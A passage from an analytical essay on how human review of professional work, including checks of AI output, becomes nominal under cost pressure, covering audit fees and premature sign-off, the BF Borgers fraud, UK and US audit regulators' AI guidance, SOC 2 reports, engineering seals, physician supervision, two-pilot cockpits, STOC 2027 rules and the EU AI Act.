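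Suppose an audit should take 2,000 hours at $100 an hour, or $200,000, but a firm wins it with a bid of $100,000. The firm can accept $50 an hour, cut the work to 1,000 hours, or try to make up the difference by selling the client tax advice and consulting. Walker and Doll report that some people saw the audit mainly as a "loss leader" for other services. Selling those services can pay for a full audit, but it gives the partner a strong reason to stay on good terms with the managers whose figures the firm checks.

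Walker and Doll, who worked for Price Waterhouse, argued that auditing was still a good business. Accounting and auditing revenue per partner at the eight firms rose 38% between 1983 and 1987, while consumer prices rose about 14%, so the discounts hadn't ruined the firms. But revenue per partner also rises when each partner oversees more audits, which leaves less time to review each one.

Other leaders of the profession were more worried, and in 1985 an AICPA committee warned that accountants were losing their self-restraint and basic professional values faster than ever before. Doron (2022) writes in *Could Accounting Have Saved itself from the Antitrust Laws?* that many people blame the antitrust investigations for making firms put growth and profit ahead of audit quality. He finds that the officials involved didn't understand the audit profession well. Antitrust law usually assumes that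 lower prices help the customer, but an audit is mainly for people who don't choose or pay the auditor.

### Time budgets and premature sign-off

An audit firm's time budget sets how many hours staff should spend on each step, such as confirming that the client's inventory exists. An auditor who runs out of hours can ask for more, keep working without recording the time, or mark the step as done without doing it. The last option is called premature sign-off. Because each step is a check on the client's figures, premature sign-off is a small-scale form of nominal review.

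In a 1978 survey of 1,526 people for the AICPA, J. G. Rhode found that most American public accountants had done this at some time. Bernardi and Arnold, in *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, say that later surveys found a fairly constant rate. Rhode's survey came out at about the time the bidding ban ended, so open price competition can't explain most of what they had done. If the rate then stayed level while discounts spread in the 1980s, fee competition may have added little to it.

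Bernardi and Arnold presented a case to 494 auditors at five of the six largest American firms. In it, a senior auditor checking a client's inventory has nearly used up the budgeted time and thinks the job needs more work, but the supervisor refuses to allow extra hours. The participants estimated how likely the senior auditor was to take each of four actions.

| What the auditor does | Average estimate |
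|---|---|
| Finishes the work and reports all the extra time | 32.8% |
| Finishes the work and reports some of the extra time | 41.3% |
| Finishes the work and reports only the budgeted time | About 19% |
| Stops when the budget runs out and signs off | 6.8% |

These are predictions about an imaginary colleague. Bernardi and Arnold chose this method because people tend to understate their own misconduct, but it can't show how often auditors really do it. If the 6.8% estimate is right, an audit has ten such steps, and the decisions are independent, there is about a 51% chance that someone signs off on at least one step without finishing it.

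The estimate for premature sign-off was about the same whether the whole audit was slightly over budget (6.7%) or well over (6.9%). The auditor's record of meeting budgets made no difference either. But the supervisor refused extra time in every version, so the experiment didn't test whether a more generous budget would have prevented premature sign-off.

Unreported hours do less immediate harm, because the auditor finishes the work, but they make next year's budget too small. If a step takes 50 hours and the auditor records 40, the firm will probably allow 40 again. Similarly, if an auditor spends three hours checking an AI system's work but records one, the system will look more efficient than it is, and the firm may promise clients a discount it can't afford.

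### Whether cheaper audits were worse audits

The best evidence that audits remained sound came from peer reviews, in which accounting firms inspected each other's quality controls. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (1996) analyzed the results for firms that audited public companies and found that most had effective controls. It also reported that the profession and its federal regulator had found no conclusive evidence that ordinary consulting work compromised auditors' independence. However, GAO said concerns remained about auditors' independence and their responsibility for detecting fraud.

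The peer reviews are only moderately reassuring, because a firm can have good controls on paper while its staff skip steps, and firms that review each other have reasons to be lenient. But the surveys of premature sign-off don't show that lower fees made it more common, and neither the reviews nor the surveys measure how many errors an audit missed after its fee fell.

To test whether lower fees make audits worse, it would be fairer to compare similar companies before and after some of them negotiated a discount than to compare cheap audits with expensive ones. An audit may cost less because the company's accounts are simple or because the auditor can do the same work in fewer hours. The test would count how many companies later had to correct their accounts, though it would miss errors nobody discovered.

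### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added

Accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom ended the profession's reliance on peer review for public-company audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for these audits and to inspect and discipline the firms that conduct them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, oversees the board.

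According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the PCAOB must inspect firms with 100 or more public-company clients every year and other firms that audit public companies at least once every three years. It publishes a report on each inspection. Inspectors examine a selection of audits and check, among other things, whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. This tests human review much better than checking whether a partner signed.

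The Act also directed the board to require a second partner to approve each audit report. The engagement quality review meets this requirement. The rule applies to every firm that audits public companies, so none can lawfully offer a lower price by skipping the review.

A second reviewer is useful only if they can change the outcome. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis recalls that Adelphia's auditor had flagged the company's audit for extra scrutiny and assigned a special review partner. The government alleged that this partner's involvement didn't become an effective control over the final audit. More hours of checking wouldn't have fixed the problem at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, where Logothetis says the right accounting answer didn't reliably prevail even when people knew it.

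### BF Borgers

The BF Borgers case showed that an audit firm could fake both the audit and the required second review. The SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, in a case covering more than 1,500 filings by the firm's clients between January 2021 and June 2023. At Borgers's direction, staff copied the records of earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The records described planning meetings that had never happened and falsely stated that Borgers and an engagement quality reviewer had approved the work.

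The SEC found that the firm failed to obtain the required quality reviews. The firm had 369 clients in this period, and at least 75% of the client filings that relied on its work included audits or reviews that didn't meet the PCAOB's standards. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted permanent bans from practicing before the SEC.

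The charges came in May 2024, about 40 months after the period they covered began. If the firm had at least 100 public clients at a time, the PCAOB had to inspect it every year, so it could have done so well before the charges. Inspections can uncover this kind of fraud, but perhaps only after investors have relied on hundreds of bad audits.

A regulator might have become suspicious sooner by estimating the hours available for each audit from public filings alone. The firm's audit reports appeared in more than 500 filings over 30 months. If each was a separate audit and Borgers led them all, he had fewer than ten working hours for each, and less after time for the firm's quarterly reviews. The daily limit on Pap smears applies the same idea, but audits vary much more in size, so a high count would justify an inspection without proving fraud.

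The $14 million in penalties came to about $9,300 per filing, enough to pay for 39 hours of work at $240 an hour. A proper audit could easily take longer, so the fines alone might have cost less than doing the audits properly. The bans were a much stronger deterrent because they ended the business.

BF Borgers copied its records without AI, and an inspector can recognize copied records by comparing them with last year's. But a language model could write a different version for every client and year. Inspectors will probably have to rely less on how convincing the records look and do more to confirm that the work happened, for example by contacting the client or checking when staff opened the documents.

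### KPMG asks its auditor for a discount

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, recently pressed its own auditor to lower its fee. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, KPMG International, which coordinates the firm's national partnerships, told Grant Thornton UK that AI should make the audit cheaper and threatened to find another auditor unless Grant Thornton cut its fee significantly. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025.

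KPMG International also argued that its accounts weren't especially complicated and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years. Both are ordinary reasons for a lower fee, so AI may not explain the whole discount. Grant Thornton declined to discuss the negotiation but said its fees reflect the cost of people and technology and may change as those costs do. It added that high-quality audits "rely heavily on expert human judgment."

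Whether this discount threatens review depends on how much time AI saves once the time spent checking its work is subtracted. Suppose an audit takes 1,000 hours without AI, and the client gets a discount worth 140 hours. If AI saves 200 hours but adds 60 hours of checking, the firm breaks even, leaving aside the cost of the software. If checking takes 120 hours, the firm is 60 hours short. The partners can accept a lower profit, or the staff can halve the time they spend checking.

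Checking AI's work seems to take up a noticeable share of the time it saves. Gaetano (2026) reports in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* that accountants are losing some of their saved time to verification. Company finance teams are also spending more time fact-checking AI, according to a report from the software company Datarails, described by Bramwell (2026) in *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time*. Most finance chiefs in that report don't trust AI to prepare material for the board. These findings suggest that many people are still checking AI's work, but they don't show how many errors those people catch.

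Accountants' training in AI hasn't kept up with their use of it. Business Quarter's *Accountants embrace AI as training lags* (2026) describes an international survey in which 83% of working chartered accountants used AI at least weekly and 41% used it daily. Fewer than half of respondents had received AI training through their organizations. Without training, an experienced accountant may still recognize a wrong number but may not check for omissions, because they don't know that the tool tends to leave things out.

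In a survey cited by the Irish Times, average audit fees rose in every European country but one. AI may have started to affect competition in ways other than price. Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures* reports that KPMG's American firm credited its AI platform with winning an audit from a competitor. PwC and KPMG plan to cut hundreds of audit jobs, but they attribute the cuts to fewer mid-level staff leaving for other work.

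### The UK guidance on human review

In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, issued what it called the world's first guidance on using AI in audits. The FRC had already found that the six largest British firms used AI in their audits without formally assessing how it affected quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025).

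The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines a "human in the loop" as someone who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs" while it is running. Because the definition says "or", an auditor who only types the instructions would meet it by directing the system, without reviewing the answer. For systems that carry out many steps on their own, the person may set the goal and check the work only at certain points.

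Under the guidance, human review is one of four ways to reduce the risk of bad output. The others are designing the system well, testing and certifying it before use, and training staff and setting rules for how they use it. Firms use professional judgment to decide how much of each to do. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, less extensive review may be appropriate.

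If an AI tool makes errors in 10% of its outputs and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 2% of outputs are still wrong after review. A tool with a 2% error rate does equally well without review. But a firm can test a tool before using it, whereas the reviewers' catch rate depends on how carefully they work under pressure. If they catch only 20% of the first tool's errors, 8% of its outputs stay wrong. A firm that relies on review therefore needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate as well as the tool's error rate.

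The FRC also argues that a tool with more errors can be acceptable if it makes the whole audit better. Suppose 50 of a company's 10,000 contracts contain a serious accounting problem. An auditor who reads 60 contracts chosen at random has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of them. An AI system that reads all 10,000 and misses a fifth of the problems would find 40. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the sound contracts, staff would have 239 contracts to examine. Examining them would take more work than reading the sample, but the audit would be far better.

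In one of the FRC's examples, an AI system summarizes the minutes of a company's board meetings and flags passages that might matter to the audit. The hypothetical firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. This is a sensible way to catch omissions, but it saves little reading time. An auditor who is over budget could easily skip the minutes and sign off on the summary.

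The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI mentions automation bias in several places but gives it little attention compared with technical design. Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology board of the accountants' institute ICAEW, made this criticism in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), though he overstated it slightly by complaining that the guidance had buried the problem in a single paragraph. In the guidance, the FRC tells firms to teach staff about automation bias and how to avoid it, but doesn't ask them to measure how many AI errors their reviewers catch.

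The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) says accountability for using AI and for the quality of audits is unchanged. Mark Babington, an FRC executive director, told auditors, "You can't blame it on the box." Legal responsibility gives partners a reason to review AI work, but only to the extent that they expect someone to discover their mistakes.

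### Less review and fewer inspections in Britain

The FRC may eventually expect less human review than it does now. According to DataSnipper's *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, said the expected level of review could look very different within a few years. DataSnipper paraphrases this part of McConnon's talk, and it has an interest in the prediction because it sells audit automation software. But the prediction is consistent with guidance that lets firms reduce review when a tool has performed well in testing.

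Audit inspectors haven't yet tested how this works in practice. McConnon said that inspections lag about a year behind the audits, and that firms first used generative AI mostly for general productivity rather than audit procedures. The FRC wrote its guidance before its inspectors had found problems. It planned a review later in 2026 of how the eight largest firms use generative AI, which should provide better evidence than the firms' own descriptions.

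Meanwhile, the FRC will grade fewer audits at firms that consistently do well. *An evolved audit supervision approach* (2026), which the FRC published six days before the AI guidance, shifts attention to firms' quality management systems. The FRC has also dropped its aim of inspecting the audits of the FTSE 350, Britain's largest listed companies, over a five-year period, which implied about 70 inspections a year.

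Bloomberg Tax's *UK to Ease Oversight of Big Audit Firms in Starmer's Growth Push* (2026) links the change to the government's economic growth agenda. The FRC says that strong quality systems justify the change and that the regulator will add ungraded inspections aimed at particular risks. During its consultation, people who use company accounts emphasized the value of independent file inspections. Smaller audit firms worried that the FRC would shift its attention from the large firms to them.

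Both FRC policies are reasonable by themselves. A firm with a well-tested tool may need less human review, and a regulator with a limited budget should spend more time on weak firms. Together, though, they let the firms with the best records decide how much review their AI needs while fewer inspectors see the results. A firm's good record on audits done mostly by people also may not predict how well it will do on audits done mostly by AI. The FRC could reduce this risk by using some of its remaining inspections to check randomly chosen audits that relied heavily on AI.

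### The new direction of the American regulator

The PCAOB is moving in a similar direction. Logothetis, a longtime auditor who became its chairman in early 2026, wants inspections to focus mainly on firms' quality control systems. Inspectors would still examine individual audits to see how those systems work in practice. He said this isn't a retreat from file reviews, and in Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) he suggested that the change could lead to more of them.

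The argument for inspecting systems is strong. The PCAOB can examine only a small selection of audits and doesn't choose them by statistical sampling, so the results can't show a firm's overall error rate. Fixing a faulty system could improve thousands of audits. Logothetis cites Marcum, an audit firm that the government alleged had grown beyond its capacity. The overload affected supervision and engagement quality review, and inspectors who looked at only a few files might have treated each failure as an isolated mistake.

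But a system can look good to outsiders even if nobody follows it. BF Borgers's records said a quality reviewer had approved the work, and Pinsent Masons had a policy requiring a qualified person to check AI output. Inspectors need to read individual files to find out whether a system is being followed. The change will strengthen human review if inspectors use what they learn about a firm's system to pick suspicious audits, and weaken it if they spend more time reading policies.

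Politics makes the direction harder to judge. The SEC has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB welcomes new chair, board members amid historic pay cuts* reports a 52% pay cut for the chair and predicts that the new leaders will take a more moderate approach that reflects more of the profession's views. In September the board eased its new quality control standard, QC 1000 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in November, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

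However, Prickett (2026) reports in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* that the PCAOB has created five specialist units to strengthen its investigations. It is too early to know how many cases they will bring.

The latest inspection results show a large improvement, but it may not be real. In 2022 and 2023, inspectors found that the four largest firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 26% of the audits examined. The share fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the probability that the overall fall from 2024 to 2025 happened by chance at about 1 in 14,000, and suggests that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings.

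That suspicion is speculative, as the blog acknowledges. Auditors may have improved, or inspectors may have chosen easier audits. KPMG says its AI tools help auditors improve their documentation, so AI could also have made the files more complete without making the audits better. It isn't possible to tell from the published rates which explanation is right. Companies that hire the four firms could learn more by asking their auditors what was in the draft inspection reports and which findings the board later dropped.

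### Compliance reports signed within days

Some accounting work gets much less public scrutiny than the audit of a listed company. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company, often a software provider, protects its customers' data. The company pays for the report and wants a good result quickly so it can win contracts. Its customers rely on the report but usually can't see how the firm did its testing.

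In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates this process, of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver's *Delve* alleges that the platform supplied records of board meetings and tests that never happened, and that audit firms rubber-stamped the reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certifications could themselves be liable.

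Delve denies generating the reports. According to Development Corporate, Delve describes itself as an automation platform that gives auditors templates, and says the audit firms are independent and accredited. One allegation is that 99.8% of 494 reports contained identical boilerplate text, with the same grammatical errors. Shared text is weak evidence of fraud because templates are supposed to produce it, but the repeated errors suggest that nobody edited the reports carefully. Identical test results for different companies, or conclusions written before the auditor received any evidence, would be much stronger proof.

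The AICPA's concerns go beyond one company. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Carl Mayes, who oversees ethics and firm quality at the AICPA, says some firms are "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" without using the professional judgment that the standards require. The AICPA has been monitoring firms that produce many SOC reports. The same journal's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* says accountants often sign these reports within days or weeks. It also warns of conflicts of interest when a platform refers clients to an accountant and promises those clients a favorable result.

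A fast SOC 2 report can still be sound, because software can collect a company's security settings in seconds and an accountant may need little time to judge them. But the platform can send its clients to another accountant if the first one asks too many questions, so a careful accountant risks losing all of the platform's referrals. This makes SOC 2 reports more vulnerable to review in name only than public-company audits, which are at least subject to PCAOB inspection.

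State licensing boards and peer reviewers could start by counting how many reports each accountant signs. An accountant who works 2,000 hours a year and signs 500 reports can spend at most four hours on each, on average. Reviewers could then examine the evidence behind a random selection of those reports and check whether the accountant opened it.

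## Rules and market structures that have kept review real

Rules and markets can protect review by giving reviewers more time, making them more likely to catch errors, making the firm bear more of the loss, and making outsiders more likely to discover that nobody did the review. Counting how many reports an accountant signs does little good unless someone has the right to ask for the count and the power to act on it.

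The break-even formula leaves out penalties for skipping a review that would have found nothing. Let *r* be the chance that an inspector discovers a skipped review, and *K* the penalty. Review then pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* + *r* × *K* > the cost of the review.

At a 2% error rate, the invented firm gains $80 by skipping a $200 review. A penalty above $8,000 removes that gain if inspectors check one review in a hundred, but the penalty has to exceed $80,000 if they check one in a thousand. Liability alone could also remove the gain if clients traced a third of the errors to the firm instead of a fifth. Inspectors can also discover a skipped review long before an error the review would have caught comes to light.

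### The earlier cases side by side

| Case | Visible errors | Opponent or inspector | Limit on volume | Who bears the loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pap smears before the federal cap | Rarely, often years later | Inspectors, who missed problems | Weak, since readers could volunteer for more | Patients | Rushed reading |
| Pap smears under the cap | Rarely | Inspectors who reread some slides | 100 slides a day | Patients, but laboratories can lose their certificates | More time per slide, with weaker evidence of better accuracy |
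| Foreclosure affidavits before 2010 | Only if someone questioned the signer | Few homeowners' lawyers | None | Homeowners | Nominal review |
| Foreclosure affidavits after the 2012 settlement | Yes, in tested samples | Independent monitor | No number, but a ban on volume-based pay | Servicers faced large penalties | Servicers passed the final tests |
| Cigna's PxDx denials | Mostly to patients who appealed | Very few appeals | None | Patients | Batch signing |
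| Documents in lawsuits | Partly, through samples | Opposing lawyers and judges | None | Both sides | Software and sampling replaced much of the reading |
| Translation | Rarely to buyers who can't read the text | Usually none | None | Buyers and readers | Cheaper checks or none |
| Public-company audits before 2002 | Often only after a collapse | Other audit firms | None | Mostly investors | Good peer reviews, then major scandals |
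| Public-company audits since 2002 | Often only after a collapse | PCAOB inspectors | None | Mostly investors, but firms can lose the right to audit | Compulsory second review, which BF Borgers faked |
| Swedish breast screening | Yes, as later cancers | Researchers running a trial | None | Patients | One reader replaced two for most exams |

Where a check improved or a good substitute replaced it, outsiders could usually examine the work or count the errors, though that wasn't enough at BF Borgers. Ten cases, several chosen because of a scandal, can't establish a general rule, but they give little support to the idea that liability alone works when nobody can see the errors.

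Only the laboratories had a numerical limit. CLIA's cap applies to each reader, so it still binds when output grows, but it suits slides better than contracts, which can run from two pages to two hundred. The cap also makes reviewers the bottleneck, so an industry has a strong incentive to ask that each AI-assisted item count as half an item.

### Responsible charge in engineering

In the United States, a licensed engineer seals the plans for a building or bridge before anyone builds it. North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS, says in its *NC Bulletin Fall 2025* (2025) that engineers may seal a plan only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work through "direct control and personal supervision," so reading the finished plan is not enough.

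California's definition of responsible charge in BPELSG's *Professional Engineers Act* (2025) requires independent control and direction of the work. It expressly excludes financial liability, so promising to pay for mistakes does not put an engineer in responsible charge. The state's regulation, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 16 § 404.1*, lists the decisions the engineer must make, such as which design alternatives to investigate and which standards and materials to use. The engineer must also be able to answer other engineers' questions about those decisions. A board can apply that test years later, and having signed the work does not help an engineer pass it.

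"Plan stamping" means sealing work that one neither prepared nor supervised. Hawaii DCCA's *Notice Regarding Plan Stamping Consumer Resources* (2025) lists it as misconduct in its own right, so the board can act even if no building has failed.

The penalties may be too small, though. PDH-Pro's *A Tough Lesson* describes a Kentucky engineer who sealed a plan by a drafter he didn't control, for a project he hadn't heard of until someone asked him to sign. He got a $5,000 fine and a 60-hour ethics course. An engineer who sold stamps for $500 each would earn back that fine with ten stamps, so losing the license has to be a realistic threat. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Practice* lists sign-off without proper review among the most common problems in New York discipline cases from 2016 to 2025. PDH-Pro sells courses to engineers, so it has some interest in emphasizing the danger.

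Some firms evade the rule by leaving the engineer out. In a 2026 case, Oklahoma's engineering board found that a firm had falsely presented plans as prepared under responsible charge. An engineer who had left the firm in 2023 told the board that the plans weren't his and he hadn't authorized them. Permit offices could make this harder by notifying engineers whenever someone files plans under their names.

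The rules also allow exceptions to full supervision. Most states exempt much of the engineering that manufacturers do on their own products. Utah's rule, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets an engineer seal plans that another licensed professional prepared, after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. According to Alabama BELS's *The Standard Issue 21* (2025), the board accepts remote supervision case by case if the company has a detailed plan that includes how often supervisor and trainee will meet.

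The strict rule is attractive for AI work because an engineer who only reads a finished AI design at the end probably isn't in responsible charge, while one who chooses the alternatives and standards and then has AI run the calculations plausibly could be. But meeting the rule takes an engineer's time throughout the project, and the rules quoted here don't limit how many projects one engineer may have. If AI lets an engineer take on forty projects instead of four, the time for each falls by 90% and the legal duty stays the same. Boards would then need to pick sealed plans at random and question the engineers about them, which costs more than waiting for complaints.

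### Supervising physicians for hire

More than half of American states let nurse practitioners diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a physician's involvement, but many others require a written agreement with one. The physician may work elsewhere, and commercial services match nurse practitioners with physicians for a monthly fee.

Suppose a physician charges six nurse practitioners $500 a month each and reviews ten charts a month from each of them, at five minutes a chart. That is five hours of work for $3,000. A physician who skips the charts still gets the $3,000, and one who asks many awkward questions may lose the contract. The nurse practitioners choose and pay their reviewer, as a company does its auditor, but the physician may have no other connection to the practice.

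Medicare also pays more for supervised visits. It generally pays 85% of the physician's rate when a nurse practitioner bills for a visit, but the full rate when the visit counts as "incident to" a physician's care. To qualify for the full rate, the physician must have started the treatment and be available, but doesn't have to see the patient that day.

Anesthesia has a stricter rule. To collect Medicare's fee for medical direction, an anesthesiologist may direct at most four operations at once and must personally examine each patient beforehand and take part in the most demanding stages. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns, Saager and colleagues, 2022) compared patients whose anesthesiologists were covering different numbers of operations. About 5.1% of patients died or had a major complication when the anesthesiologist covered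 between one and two operations on average, and about 5.8% did when the average was between three and four. Hospitals didn't assign the staffing at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap, but it is what one would expect if each patient gets less supervision when the anesthesiologist covers more operations.

Nurses' organizations have lobbied against compulsory agreements, while physicians' organizations have mostly defended them. Where the physician never looks at a chart, the nurses have the better argument, because ending the requirement would save the fee without removing any real review.

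AI companies could pay for signatures in the same way, and Utah's prescription pilot already puts a physician's name on renewals the physician may never see. Texas lets a physician supervise at most seven full-time nurse practitioners or physician assistants, but limiting the number of supervised clinicians would do little to restrict a physician's caseload if one AI system did the work of a thousand. A useful cap would have to limit the number of patients or prescriptions instead.

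### Ownership limits and private equity

Ownership rules are meant to protect professional judgment from outside investors. Nearly every American state bars people who aren't lawyers from owning law firms. Many states don't let ordinary companies practice medicine through employed physicians, and licensed accountants generally have to own a majority of any firm that issues audit opinions. Licensed owners have more to lose from a scandal than an investor who can sell their stake.

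Investors usually get around these limits with two companies. A licensed professional owns the practice, and the investors own a management company that supplies the practice's staff, offices and software for a fee. Accounting firms use a similar split. When the private equity firm TowerBrook invested in EisnerAmper in 2021, the accountants kept a separate firm to issue audit opinions. The licensed owner is formally independent but may depend on the investors for nearly everything the practice needs. In 2025, Oregon tightened its limits on how much control management companies have over medical practices.

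The evidence on private equity is strongest in hospitals. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar hospitals. Complications such as falls and bloodstream infections rose by about 25% relative to the comparison group. In-hospital deaths fell slightly, possibly because the acquired hospitals were treating younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere. These findings are a good reason to worry about quality after a buyout, but the study didn't measure whether anyone skipped a review.

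There is much less evidence on audits. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the PCAOB to write standards for firms with private equity owners, and the board's investor advisers also named private capital as a high risk, but these warnings are predictions. In the same round of comments, the audit firm RSM asked inspectors to concentrate on judgment rather than "documentation formalities," which is reasonable as long as inspectors can still use documents to see who looked at what.

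Ownership limits reduce firms' access to outside capital, and they don't stop a licensed owner who wants to skip the work, as Benjamin Borgers did. AI raises the profit from cutting review, so both investors and partners who own their firms will have more reason to press for such cuts.

### Why airlines still need two pilots

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights by all jets, and by other airplanes with more than nine passenger seats. Each pilot can catch the other's mistakes and take over if the other becomes ill. Airbus and Dassault proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* linked the proposal to a shortage of pilots. In 2023, the regulator, EASA, thought it might allow the practice as early as 2027.

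It then paid for a study of whether the change would be safe. In their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot in the cruise is as safe as flying with two. They drew on simulator experiments, a large survey, industry interviews and earlier research.

Part of the problem is noticing that the lone pilot is unwell. In one simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to recognize that a colleague was incapacitated. Sensors that track eyes or heart rate aren't yet as reliable as a colleague, especially in subtle cases, and a colleague can also ask the pilot what is wrong. Software that looks for illogical inputs won't help much during hours of cruising, when the pilot makes none.

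The resting pilot isn't an immediate backup either. People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and several pilots in the experiments thought it unrealistic to expect a colleague to finish a recovery period before helping in an emergency. Airlines already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to recover, but the proposed solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes.

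Rutten and colleagues found no adequate replacement for cross-checking. Aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but the pilot would have to check their own work on the rest. This leaves the burden of proof with the companies that want to remove the check. It doesn't prove that solo cruising could never be safe, because the manufacturers hadn't shared details of all their planned systems.

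The financial case for smaller crews was also weaker than expected. The researchers expected new costs for automation and training, and little saving unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on ordinary two-pilot flights first, and has moved its decision on smaller crews to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

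A law firm or hospital could copy the burden of proof more easily than the requirement for a second person. An airline can't claim that an empty seat had a pilot in it, and both pilots will be on board in any crash. The number of flights also doesn't rise sharply when the autopilot improves. Two full reviews of an AI draft, at 109 minutes each based on OpenAI's benchmark, would cost $872 for a document that took under five minutes to produce. Rivals wouldn't have to do the same unless the law applied to everyone.

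### The STOC 2027 submission rules

At scientific conferences, too, drafts are easy to produce and reviewers are scarce. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

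The video, like the engineer's duty to answer questions, requires the person whose name is on the work to show some understanding of it. Publishing the names gives people more reason not to submit nonsense. The cap is the weakest part because it limits submissions per author, not the total, so a hundred authors working alone could still send in 500. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November.

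If each paper needs three reviews of six hours each, the 865 extra papers require about 15,600 more hours of reviewing. A cap on each reviewer's workload, like the one for Pap smears, would prevent overload, but the conference would have to turn papers away unread or recruit less qualified reviewers.

AI can also write a good script for a video. A live ten-minute conversation would be harder to fake, and holding one for every submission would take about 280 hours of expert time in total, which is small compared with the time spent reviewing. STOC was less strict for its 2026 conference. It offered authors an optional AI review that checked their mathematics and that the program committee never saw. Such a review can help remove errors before submission, but it doesn't test whether the author understands the proof. There is no evidence yet on how well the 2027 rules work.

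### What European law asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act sets oversight rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

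None of this requires an overseer to examine every case or catch a minimum share of errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways a regulator could check for compliance. The first is a list of questions, such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. The second is an experiment that measures whether overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly. The list is inexpensive, but a company with purely nominal review could pass it. The experiment tests whether review works, but it takes specialists and money, and might have to be repeated for a new version of the AI.

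Article 14 goes further only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. More reviewers may help less than expected. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that people's detection rate for false matches fell by more than half at the strictest matching threshold, because the algorithm makes fewer mistakes there but the remaining ones look more convincing. A stricter setting can still be much safer overall. If it cuts false matches from 100 to 10 and the catch rate falls from 60% to 25%, the number that get through drops from 40 to about eight.

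The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Makers can also keep selling a model already on the market before the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff, and companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of AI knowledge. Most audit software and law firm drafting tools fall outside the high-risk categories.

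Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Under the first two, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

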